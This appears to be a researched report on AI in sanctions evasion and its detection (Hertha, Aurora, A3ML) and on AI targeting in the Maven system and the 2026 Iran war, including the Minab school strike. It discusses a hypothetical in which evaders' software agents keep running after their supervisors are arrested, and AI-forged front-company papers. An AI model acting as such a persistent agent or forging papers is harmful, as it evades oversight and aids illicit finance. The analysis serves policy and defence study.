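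A case from the United Arab Emirates shows that consistent documents aren't always enough to hide a front company. A company applied for permits to export about $25,000 worth of electrical inverters, which also had possible military uses. Its papers were inconsistent about the seller and the country of origin, which a language model could have corrected. But investigators also found that the supposed seller mainly traded in nuts, and they concluded from an inspection of the exporter's premises that it was a front for the buyer. An evader with AI might have picked a more plausible seller, but if that seller were a real company, it could still have told investigators that it never sold the goods.

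Mass-produced forgeries may also give investigators new links to follow. One bank in FATF's December study became suspicious of a company's payments and asked for photographs of its premises. The bank's image-analysis system found that the background closely resembled a counterfeit document from another customer, whom the bank already considered high-risk. The bank concluded that the business was probably fictitious. If one AI system produced the papers for hundreds of companies, similar wording, layouts or images might connect them as shared addresses do now, unless the evader varied them carefully enough.

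### Does software replace the "key node"?

Arnold's worry that software agents could keep working after their supervisors are arrested is partly about speed. Replacing a key node, a person the rest of a smuggling network depends on, can take months, while a copy of an agent can start work at once.

This is right about some jobs, since AI could replace a bookkeeper, a forger or a person who schedules payments. But many of the people in OFAC's examples were involved because the sanctioned person trusted them with property. Kerimov worked through his nephew. Another oligarch, Vladimir Potanin, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his young children. Software can't replace these people because it can't legally own a company or a yacht. An evader can register an invented person as the owner, but then risks losing the property if a bank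 or court asks that person to appear.

North Korea relies on human brokers to exchange the cryptocurrency its hackers steal for ordinary money. The brokers send some of that money to front companies, which buy goods for the state. In April 2023, American prosecutors unsealed charges against a representative of a North Korean bank, alleging that he had worked with two such brokers. AI might choose the broker or time the transfer, but the broker still needs cash and a bank account, and must be willing to take the risk. FATF notes that these brokers are concentrated in certain jurisdictions, so investigators can focus there.

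Networks can also survive the loss of a member without AI. FATF reports suspicions that North Korean bankers manage large numbers of Chinese debit cards in the names of hundreds of other people. Because the accounts are so spread out, closing some does limited damage, and the authorities struggle to find the rest. A7's staff likewise moved payments to the UAE after trouble with a bank in Hong Kong. AI could make such recoveries quicker and cheaper, so Arnold's point is better stated as one of degree.

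The agents would themselves depend on computers to run on, passwords for the bank accounts and someone to pay for the computers and accounts. Investigators who seized the credentials could stop every copy that relied on them, and proposed identity checks for cloud customers and AI agents would target these dependencies. An evader could keep spare accounts and credentials, but would have to set up and hide each one.

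### Hertha, Aurora and A3ML

The best-documented test on the enforcers' side is *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment by the Bank of England and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks. It examined whether the operator of a national payment system could help banks find money laundering. A bank knows a lot about its own customers but little about where money goes after it leaves the bank. The operator sees payments between all the banks, but in the experiment it had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identities for the two parties.

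Generative models trained on anonymised bank records produced a synthetic dataset of 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, to which the researchers added 2,000 invented laundering schemes of ten types. About 1 per cent of the accounts were illicit. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on seven of the types and held back the other three to test it on unfamiliar behaviour. Each method then flagged the 1 per cent of accounts it rated riskiest.

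| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of scheme seen in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The much-quoted 26 per cent improvement is the rise from 33 to 41 per cent for new types of scheme, a gain of about eight percentage points. Arnold mistakenly describes it as AI finding behaviour that rule-based systems had missed entirely. The banks in the comparison used equivalent machine-learning models, so the experiment measured the value of seeing the whole payment network, not of replacing rules with AI.

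Hertha is some way from tracing shell companies. The BIS Innovation Hub's project covered payments in one country and left out business accounts, company ownership records and sanctions lists, whereas A7's sub-agents were businesses paying each other across borders. Hertha's laundering schemes also came from experts' descriptions, so they may have been easier for the models to recognise than the schemes of real criminals, who adapt.

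Two findings are still relevant to Arnold's prediction. The payment system's data helped most with complicated schemes that used many accounts at different banks, and for some of these it doubled the accuracy of detection. A larger shell network may therefore be easier to spot once it starts moving money, even if every company in it has perfect papers. However, the models needed confirmed past cases to learn from. A model that looked for unusual behaviour without such examples found only 6 per cent of the illicit accounts, compared with 39 per cent for the model trained on them. Investigators would therefore have to confirm some AI-run shell networks before anyone could train a detector on them.

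An earlier BIS Innovation Hub project, Aurora, also used synthetic data but looked across borders. According to the Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the first phase simulated more than 155,000 accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries, detected three times as much laundering and cut false positives by up to 80 per cent. The Hub concluded that institutions find laundering networks better by analysing data together than by working alone. Aurora's gains are not comparable with Hertha's much smaller ones because the two projects had different data and goals. The first phase ended in 2023. According to the Hub's *Project Aurora*, last updated in July 2025, the next phase is meant to produce real-world trials that could lead to a pilot.

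The American military research agency DARPA has a more ambitious programme, *A3ML* (Anticipatory and Adaptive Anti-Money Laundering). Researchers are to develop algorithms that search networks of transactions for suspicious patterns and learn to anticipate new ones, and to describe the patterns in a form that institutions can share without sharing customers' data. The work is at an early stage. HigherGov's *HR0011269E001* (2026), a record of government contracts, lists an award of up to $5.5 million to the defence company BAE Systems in January 2026, running until July 2027. The University of Southern California received a similar 18-month contract in December 2025.

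### The false-alarm problem

If evaders are rare, even a very good detector will mostly flag innocent companies. For example, if 1,000 out of 1,000,000 firms evade sanctions, a detector that catches 90 per cent of evaders and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest firms would flag 900 evaders and 9,990 honest firms. Only about 8 per cent of its 10,890 alerts would be correct. If each alert took an analyst one day to check, about 50 analysts would need a year to check them all.

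The result depends heavily on how common evasion is. If 10,000 of the million firms were evaders, about 48 per cent of the same detector's flags would be correct. In Hertha's data, 1 per cent of accounts were also illicit. Even at that rate, roughly half of the alerts were wrong in the best arrangement, since the models flagged about as many accounts as were illicit. These results may not carry over to sanctions evasion, where the true proportion is unknown and may be far lower.

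The operator can reduce the share of false alerts by flagging fewer accounts. When Hertha's payment-system model flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, about 5 per cent of the alerts were wrong. When the researchers set it to catch 51 per cent of the illicit accounts, 73 per cent of the alerts were wrong. A small investigations team would probably prefer the short list, even though it would miss most evaders.

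Another option is to run every alert through a second detector. If it were just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, it would confirm 810 of the 900 evaders and only about 100 of the 9,990 honest firms, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining alerts would be right. But the mistakes are likely to be related because both detectors use the same facts. Both can flag a new company with no website and a shared address, for example. Checks that bring in different information, such as visiting the premises or calling the supposed supplier, are more valuable, but they take people and time.

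Evaders' use of AI makes a detector's alerts less reliable. If better disguises cut the detector's success from 90 to 45 per cent, it would catch 450 evaders and still flag 9,990 honest firms, so only about 4 per cent of its alerts would be right. Checking that many false alerts could make the detector too expensive to use, even though it would still catch nearly half the evaders.

False alarms also harm honest firms, which can have their payments frozen or accounts closed. To avoid dealing with false alarms, a bank may refuse to serve small trading companies from certain countries. The BIS Innovation Hub cites reports that as many as 95 per cent of alerts in many banks' existing systems are false.

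### Does privacy law handicap the defenders?

Arnold argues that evaders have an unfair advantage in data. Banks must obey privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so a bank in Singapore can't train its model on the transactions of a bank in London. Evaders can use leaked financial records and anything else they find. Arnold proposes a legal exemption that would let banks pool coded transaction data to train models against proliferation financing, the funding of weapons of mass destruction.

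This argument has some merit. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority agrees in *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* that legal and privacy constraints often restrict the sharing of financial data. Aurora also suggests that sharing would help. But Arnold offers no case of a state training a model on leaked bank records, and an evader could not learn from such records how a particular bank's detector works. To learn that, the evader would have to send test payments, and can lose accounts and give the bank evidence to study by doing so.

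Defenders also have ways to work within the law. Hertha's gains did not require banks to share private data with the payment system. However, the banks would have to report which alerts proved correct, and that raises other legal questions. The Financial Conduct Authority has worked with the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research centre, and two companies on an artificial data set based on real British retail banking. DARPA wants to share patterns instead of records. No one has yet shown that any of these methods can replace pooled data in real sanctions cases.

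Arnold also blames rules that require banks to explain their decisions, because these discourage the use of complex models. Hertha scored models by average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding illicit accounts without flagging honest ones. With banks and the payment system working together, a deep-learning model scored 0.53 overall, against 0.50 for a simpler model based on decision trees, which are easier to explain. For new types of scheme the gap was wider, 0.24 against 0.15. The complex model therefore seems better at detecting unfamiliar behaviour, which Arnold cares about most, but neither score is high. A bank could use the complex model to choose which accounts to examine and leave its staff to find reasons they can explain.

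The larger problem may be that much of the necessary information is never collected, or that nobody acts on it. FATF (2025) found that only 16 per cent of the countries it and its partner bodies had assessed were highly or substantially effective at countering proliferation financing. According to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*, a trade article that cites Reuters, in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring domestic companies, but not foreign ones, to report their beneficial owners. In June, Switzerland's parliament left foundations and associations out of its planned ownership register, despite the government's warning that this could weaken money-laundering controls. Pooling banks' payment data would not supply the missing ownership information.

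## How does an AI targeting system turn intelligence into strikes?

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, shows sensor feeds, target records and available weapons on one map, so a user can go from a possible target to a strike order in a single program. Computer vision marks objects, and an algorithm ranks the weapons that could hit them. People confirm the objects and approve the strikes. The public knows about the system from Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir's documents and journalists' sources, so it knows the steps much better than the error rates.

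### From drone footage to one map

Project Maven began in 2017 as a narrow experiment to help analysts who were searching drone footage frame by frame. Its founding director was Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, and Google was an early contractor. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the work, and the company let the contract expire (Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*). Palantir stepped in soon afterwards. In May 2024 it won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

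Project Maven is the whole programme, including the computer-vision models that recognise targets. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see those models' output, along with much else.

According to CSIS, Maven was meant to solve three problems. There were too few people to watch drone footage. The sensors also produced data in incompatible formats, so analysts might carry printouts between terminals in different places. Cukor estimated that they spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Even when they found a target, they could not see on the same screen which aircraft or launchers could reach it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. In September he said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems, according to ExecutiveGov's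 *Cameron Stanley*.

### One launcher, from sensor to strike

Suppose the mobile missile launcher from the targeting cycle has parked beside a warehouse. The launcher is imaginary, but the steps follow the Pentagon's public demonstrations as CSIS describes them.

An AI targeting system takes in data such as drone video, satellite radar images and intercepted radio signals. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book on Maven, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The count does not measure how good or how recent each source is.

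A computer-vision model compares the drone video with patterns it learned from labelled images and puts a yellow box around the vehicle. Models of this kind usually give each detection a score, and somebody has to set the minimum score for a box to appear. Lowering that threshold catches more launchers but also puts boxes around more farm trucks. An analyst then looks at the box and accepts or rejects the label.

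Next, the software has to work out which readings belong together. It can match the vehicle in the video to the radar image by comparing positions and times, which is easy while the launcher is parked. But at 60 kilometres an hour, the launcher would cover a kilometre in a minute, so a radar image only a minute old could show a different truck. Once the software has matched the readings, the map shows the launcher alongside nearby friendly forces, the civilian population and any records about the warehouse.

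The analyst selects the launcher, and an algorithm proposes and ranks ways to strike it. In the demonstrations users compare time to strike, distance and fuel. For the imaginary launcher the list might look like this:

| Option | Time to strike | Distance | Fuel left afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket artillery | 6 minutes | 60 km | Not applicable |
| Fighter jet | 9 minutes | 110 km | 30 minutes' flying |
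| Armed drone | 15 minutes | 45 km | 5 hours' flying |

An authorized person approves one option, and the order goes out from the same interface. American doctrine requires a legal review and an estimate of civilian harm before approval, and these steps are the least visible to outsiders. CSIS's account of the demonstrations mentions neither. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists civilian-harm estimates among the tasks that AI tools in the platform perform or support, with the degree of automation varying by task.

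After the strike, analysts can see in the same feeds that a vehicle burned, but they may need other intelligence to tell whether it was a launcher or a decoy.

### What language models add

Computer vision marks detected objects with boxes on a map. A language model lets a user ask about these objects in ordinary English, such as which launchers moved towards the river last night. It can also search thousands of detections for patterns, such as launchers tending to appear two hours after a fuel truck. Sean Batir, the former Maven technology chief, told Manson that language models also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

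Palantir has demonstrated parts of this process. In a 2023 video of planned features, set in an invented scenario, an analyst asks an assistant about enemy forces, receives several courses of action and proceeds with parts of one in the same program. In March 2026, Palantir published examples in which another firm's AI system detected objects and an agent in Palantir's software answered questions about them or recommended next steps. The 2026 examples show that the software can do these tasks on cases that Palantir chose.

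Unpublished Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed list further tools. One lets users analyse documents they upload, another gives assistants access to a unit's own information, and a third lets people without programming skills build functions that use a language model. Maven also uses a language model to run a searchable library of the disclosure rules that someone must check before Americans can share intelligence with an ally.

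The best evidence of daily use comes from the BBC's anonymous sources, who include former defence officials and contractors. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* relays their account that information from satellite and drone images was passed to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and write one-page reports for superiors. None of these accounts describes a model drafting a particular plan for a real operation. Several people report having seen or known about summarising at work, but the evidence that models draft courses of action comes from Batir's description and from demonstrations.

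Reading may well be the larger job. Defence officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At a page a minute, reading that much would take 12,500 people working eight hours each, so staff can check only a small sample of what the software has read against the originals.

### How much faster is it?

In the most quoted result, from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Many regard that older cell as the most efficient in American history. Maven doesn't account for all of the hundredfold cut in staff, because networks, sensors and weapons also improved in the twenty years between the two cells. The assessment as CSIS quotes it also doesn't include how performance was measured.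 CSIS adds that the system has improved greatly since the exercises, so the result may understate what Maven can now do in the same conditions.

Manson's unnamed official credited computer vision with a tenfold speed gain and language models with a fivefold one. Together, these would make targeting 50 times as fast only if they applied to the whole process. Suppose a strike takes 100 minutes to prepare, with 80 minutes of searching and collecting data and 20 minutes of human checks and approval. Making the search and collection ten times as fast cuts the total to 28 minutes, which is less than four times as fast. A further fivefold gain in that step cuts the total to about 22 minutes. To be 50 times as fast overall, the cell would have to finish in two minutes, leaving almost no time for human checks and approval.

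Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said on American television in October 2026 that one person using AI can now plan 1,000 strikes for a single day in four hours, work that used to take 50 people two weeks (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). That is about 14 seconds per strike, which might be enough time to assign aircraft and weapons to targets that others have already examined, but not to examine a target. Sankar said in the same interview that AI does not pick the targets. The four-hour figure comes from an executive whose company sells the product. It is plausible if it covers only scheduling, but then it leaves out the work of everyone who prepared the target list.

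User numbers are firmer, though they measure something else. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. This roughly fits Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Many users probably never handle a target. Marines now file routine situation reports through a Maven application, and about 5,500 Marines used the system in one month of summer 2026. Stanley has also described new uses in logistics, force readiness and budgeting.

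### How it can fail

A record of what a building is used for can go out of date without any visible change to the building. A drone can confirm that a warehouse is still standing, but not that a family moved in last year. A shared map can show an old database entry beside live video, and both look equally current unless the display dates them. RUSI attributes the American strike on a school at Minab, in Iran, to faulty historical data, and calls this a human error because people are responsible for keeping target files accurate. That is a sensible way to assign blame, but the software still matters because a faster process leaves less time to notice an old record. A fixed rule that flagged every entry older than a set age would help and would not need AI. Palantir has instead added AI agents to check a step that the company does not run itself, according to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que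 le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

Mislabelled images cause both false detections and missed targets, and an analyst's review catches only the false detections. For example, a model might scan images of 10,000 vehicles, 50 of them launchers. If it recognised 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly marked 2 per cent of the other vehicles, it would draw 244 boxes, 45 of them correct. A careful analyst could reject all 199 wrong boxes but would not see the five launchers that the model missed, because they have no box. Before Maven, analysts would also have missed some of them, in footage that nobody watched. The danger is that commanders will assume an area with no boxes on the map has no launchers.

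Models also tend to do worse on scenery, weather or camouflage that was rare in their training images. Fixing this means retraining them on new images, many of which are classified. Mazol says the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres and that secure computing power is one of its biggest challenges, so corrections may come slowly.

The ranking of weapons can mislead even when every number in it is right. In the imaginary list, rocket artillery comes first if speed counts most. But if the launcher is likely to stay for half an hour, all three options are fast enough, and the nine minutes saved don't matter. The drone's small missile might then be the best choice because it puts the family in the warehouse at less risk, which the list doesn't show. The list also leaves out any aircraft whose data never reached the system, as well as the option of watching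 the launcher to see where it goes, and a commander who sees three ranked options may not think to ask for others. CSIS names some of the criteria the software can use but not how much weight it gives them.

Language models create a similar problem with written intelligence. A one-page report can be accurate in every sentence and still omit the doubt that an analyst put in a footnote, and an officer who reads only that page cannot tell.

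Outsiders have few ways to find out how often any of this happens. In August 2026 two Democratic members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, sent the defence secretary a letter about weapons in general, asking for a justification of deep cuts to the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office and of the decision to classify its formerly public reports, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November experts urged the Pentagon office responsible for Maven to go back to giving the public more information.

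### Which models run in it, and how permanent is it?

Anthropic's Claude was the first leading language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it powered Maven's language tools until 2026. In February the Pentagon ordered that it be phased out within six months, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on its military use.

Accounts differ on when Maven stopped using Claude. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that Maven had moved off Claude months earlier, as had 90 per cent of all classified work. He also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In early October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether. But several people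 familiar with the matter said that staff had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and that it was embedded in Maven, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Some of that use could have been in the 10 per cent of classified work that had yet to switch. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said that Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven that removing it quickly was difficult.

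By the end of 2026, the Pentagon and Palantir agree that Claude has gone. Michael has said that Maven's users work with ChatGPT and Grok. Sankar's list for the whole department also includes Google's models and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run. Users who build their own applications choose among the models. This protects the military against depending on one company, but it also means that two staffs can get different answers to the same question, and that testing one model does not show whether another is reliable.

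Maven's place in the Pentagon looks secure. On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record (a formally approved programme with a place in the Pentagon's budget) by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. Eight days before that deadline, Harper's report still mentioned only the order. Feinberg also moved oversight to Stanley's office, which was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November. The new name does not affect existing programmes, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Every Marine command, including the reserves, has had access to Maven since 1 October. Previously only selected units did.

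Spending on Maven is less certain. The Pentagon's contract with Palantir allows it to spend up to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, but this is a limit, not the amount spent so far. The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion, which Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) assigns entirely to Maven. CSIS, which describes the budget documents in more detail, says the money also pays for the Joint Fires Network, a separate battle-management platform. Congress has not approved the request. In November the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, and one analyst expected the defence spending bill to slip to early 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*.

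The $2.3 billion is meant to support a larger Pentagon plan, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, to connect the sensors and commanders of all the services and of allies. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the plan and had not set concrete goals for tracking its progress.

### NATO, Chinese and Russian designs

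NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025, according to Il Foglio, and member states have begun to buy it too. Poland signed a contract with Palantir in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). Much less is public about how these versions work than about the American one. Allies that have the software do not automatically receive American intelligence, because American officials still decide what to release. Some allies already use Maven to pass their own intelligence to Washington, according to TVN24's account of the BBC report.

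The clearest public evidence of China's approach is a concept called "multi-domain precision warfare", which the US Defense Department described in its 2022 report to Congress on the Chinese military. Under this concept, a network using big data and AI would find weak points in an opponent's forces and direct strikes from several services against them. This resembles the American plan for connecting sensors to weapons, but it only shows what Chinese planners want, not what their software can do.

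Russia has published more about its designs. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* draws on Russian military journals and more than 150 Telegram channels. Since the early 2000s, Russian planners have wanted a single automated system to link headquarters, sensors and weapons. They wrote standards for it and adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, but never got the full system working from end to end. An earlier system for front-line units, which went into production by 2018, had unreliable data links and weak resistance to jamming.

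The Defence Ministry has since turned to smaller, specialised programs. Glaz/Groza converts drone footage into target data for artillery. It covers the detection and engagement steps of the imaginary launcher strike, but not the wide choice of weapons. Svod, which the defence minister announced in August 2025, is supposed to give front-line units a shared picture of the battlefield. CSIS could not tell whether Svod is a new design or a reworking of older ones.

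Russian military assessments rate computer vision at 6 to 9 on the nine-level technology readiness scale and language processing at 1 to 3, the levels for basic research and early experiments. Developers try to close the gap by adapting foreign open-weight models, including Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA, and running them on closed military networks. CSIS judges that organisational problems hold back Russia's wider system more than technology does, because developers still learn what a headquarters needs from paper questionnaires and responsibility for the data is split among several bodies.

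## What happened when armies used AI targeting in Iran, Gaza and Ukraine?

Armies used AI targeting in all three wars, but none has published records that show what the software did. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, and their commander says AI helped staff get through the intelligence faster. Their worst known mistake, the destruction of a school in Minab, began with an old database entry. People in a hurry missed several chances to catch the error. Israeli officers have described software that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, an account the army disputes. Ukraine and Russia mainly use AI to pick out vehicles and positions in drone footage.

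### How fast was the Iran campaign?

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), more than 2,000 in the first four days, and more than 5,500 by 11 March. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days, including 2,000 command posts and 1,500 air defence targets. By these counts, American forces hit roughly 330 targets a day after the first day, 500 a day in the second week, and just under 300 a day from then until early April.

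Airwars, a British group that documents civilian harm in war, compared the opening days of the bombing of Iran with earlier campaigns. Its analysis, *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), uses the figures the armies announced.

| Campaign | Declared targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| US and Israel in Iran, first four days, 2026 | about 4,000 | about 1,000 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first day of the September 2024 escalation | 1,600 | 1,600 |
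| Israel in Gaza, first 23 days, 2023 | 11,000 | 478 |
| Israel in Iran, 12 days, June 2025 | 900 | 75 |
| US in Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | more than 1,000 | just under 20 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | just over 3,000 | about 17 |

The numbers are rough. One target can take several strikes, and one strike can use several bombs, so Airwars compared only targets. Israel did not announce a four-day total for Iran, so Airwars estimated one from the 500 targets Israel declared on the first day.

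The top row also combines the strikes of two air forces. The United States alone hit about 500 targets a day over those four days, close to Israel's rate in Gaza. In Lebanon, Israel hit more targets in one day than the United States did on its first day in Iran, although Israel's rate fell to 280 a day later that week. The American pace in Iran was therefore extraordinary mainly by American standards, at about 25 times the daily rate of the American campaign in Yemen a year earlier.

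### How much of that pace came from AI?

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" against Iran. He said the tools sifted large amounts of data and cut tasks that used to take hours or days down to seconds, while humans made the final decisions on what to shoot. Cooper did not identify any system, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. In April he said that teams used AI every day and that humans were "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*.

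The names and details come from people other than Cooper. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, described Maven at a Palantir conference the day after Cooper's first statement, and Klare takes the description to cover its use in Iran. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Maven suggested targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. They also said that Anthropic's Claude, then part of Maven, was speeding up the campaign.

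Claude may have played a smaller part than that suggests. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes Claude as an interface that connected Maven's other modules and did not itself recommend targets. Klare writes that commanders could use the combined system to list targets of a given type, such as radar stations, and rank them. Both accounts could be right if a user asked Claude for radar stations and the answer came from databases and other models.

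Craig Jones, who researches war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that strikes at this speed and volume would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" without AI. Airwars also inferred from the pace that AI was probably helping to fill the target lists. But the pace alone is weak evidence, because an air force with enough aircraft and missiles can work through a prepared list quickly, however it was made. The United States had prepared plans and targets for a war with Iran over decades, and the Israeli army says the two countries spent thousands of hours building lists before this war. AI may have mattered more in later weeks, when staff had to find new targets.

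Maven's share can't be measured without knowing how many of the 13,000 targets were on the old lists, how many Maven proposed, and how long people spent on each. Central Command has published none of these figures. Even CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies military AI, relies on media reports when it calls Maven a key enabler of the tempo.

### The Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images analysed by the Washington Post show that a wall separated the school from the base by 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The pupils were civilians, although an Associated Press investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school was one of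 more than 30 of the same name for families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions.

American records still listed the building as a Guard facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a reference number and an organisation responsible for updating it. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed, but recorded this in a system that did not connect to the main database. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports this detail and gives the fullest account so far of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. It relies on unnamed officials involved in the investigation.

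According to those officials, the Trump administration wanted an opening attack that would paralyse Iran before it could respond, which left little time to finalise the targets. The Guard's navy was a high priority. Staff loaded the Minab site into Maven with its old label, and Maven listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier wars, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

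Every target still had to pass through further stages, where analysts, lawyers and commanders traditionally check it. The Pentagon had also expanded its specialist work on preventing civilian harm after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had since cut the teams doing this work by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of the remaining specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

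Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds on the morning of 28 February. The bombing of Iran had already begun, and teachers were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak, a local government worker, told the Washington Post that he was waiting at the door for his sons, aged seven and eight, when the first explosion threw him backwards. He later identified both boys in a morgue. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars has published the names and ages of the dead, and says in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that the Associated Press drew on this work.

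Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, the officials told the Los Angeles Times. President Trump publicly suggested in March that Iran might have fired the missiles, though Iran has no Tomahawks. An outside general submitted a first version of the investigation report in April, and Central Command has held it since. In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation had replaced the review.

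In October the Pentagon was planning to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House and Senate drafts of the defence policy bill would both require its release, at least to Congress. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December.

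A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. The mission had interviewed 73 people and examined images and video of this and other events in Iran. It wrote that the American failure to update the record and confirm that the building was a military target "went beyond mere negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court's. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* notes that such missions have no judicial power. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

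### Was it the AI, the database or the rush?

The early military inquiry considered whether analysts, an AI-assisted targeting system or both had caused the error, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. Evidence since then most strongly supports the outdated database as the cause. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command had set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The satellite images, the analyst's 2019 remark and later accounts of the Pentagon investigation all fit this. One early source told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory, and another said the intended target was a nearby arms depot, but nothing published since supports either account.

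Nobody has produced evidence that an AI model mislabelled the school. The label was years old, and a former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Maven recommended the site for the first day, but given that label, any ranking that puts Guard naval facilities first would have recommended it too.

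The stronger criticism of AI is that people trusted it too much. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, for reasons the investigators could not explain. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but added that users often come to believe a tool does more than the contract requires. After the strike, Palantir built a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with it says it has already caught anomalies. A similar check before the war might have caught the anomaly in this case.

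Haste explains why nobody caught the old entry in February, but not why it was wrong. The database had been out of date for about ten years, most of them without a war to hurry people. Once the deadline came, there was little chance of anyone correcting the entry. Defense One argues that Maven let the process run faster than people could validate each step. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), the writer Kevin Baker goes further and says that asking whether Claude chose the school distracts from the human decision to compress the process.

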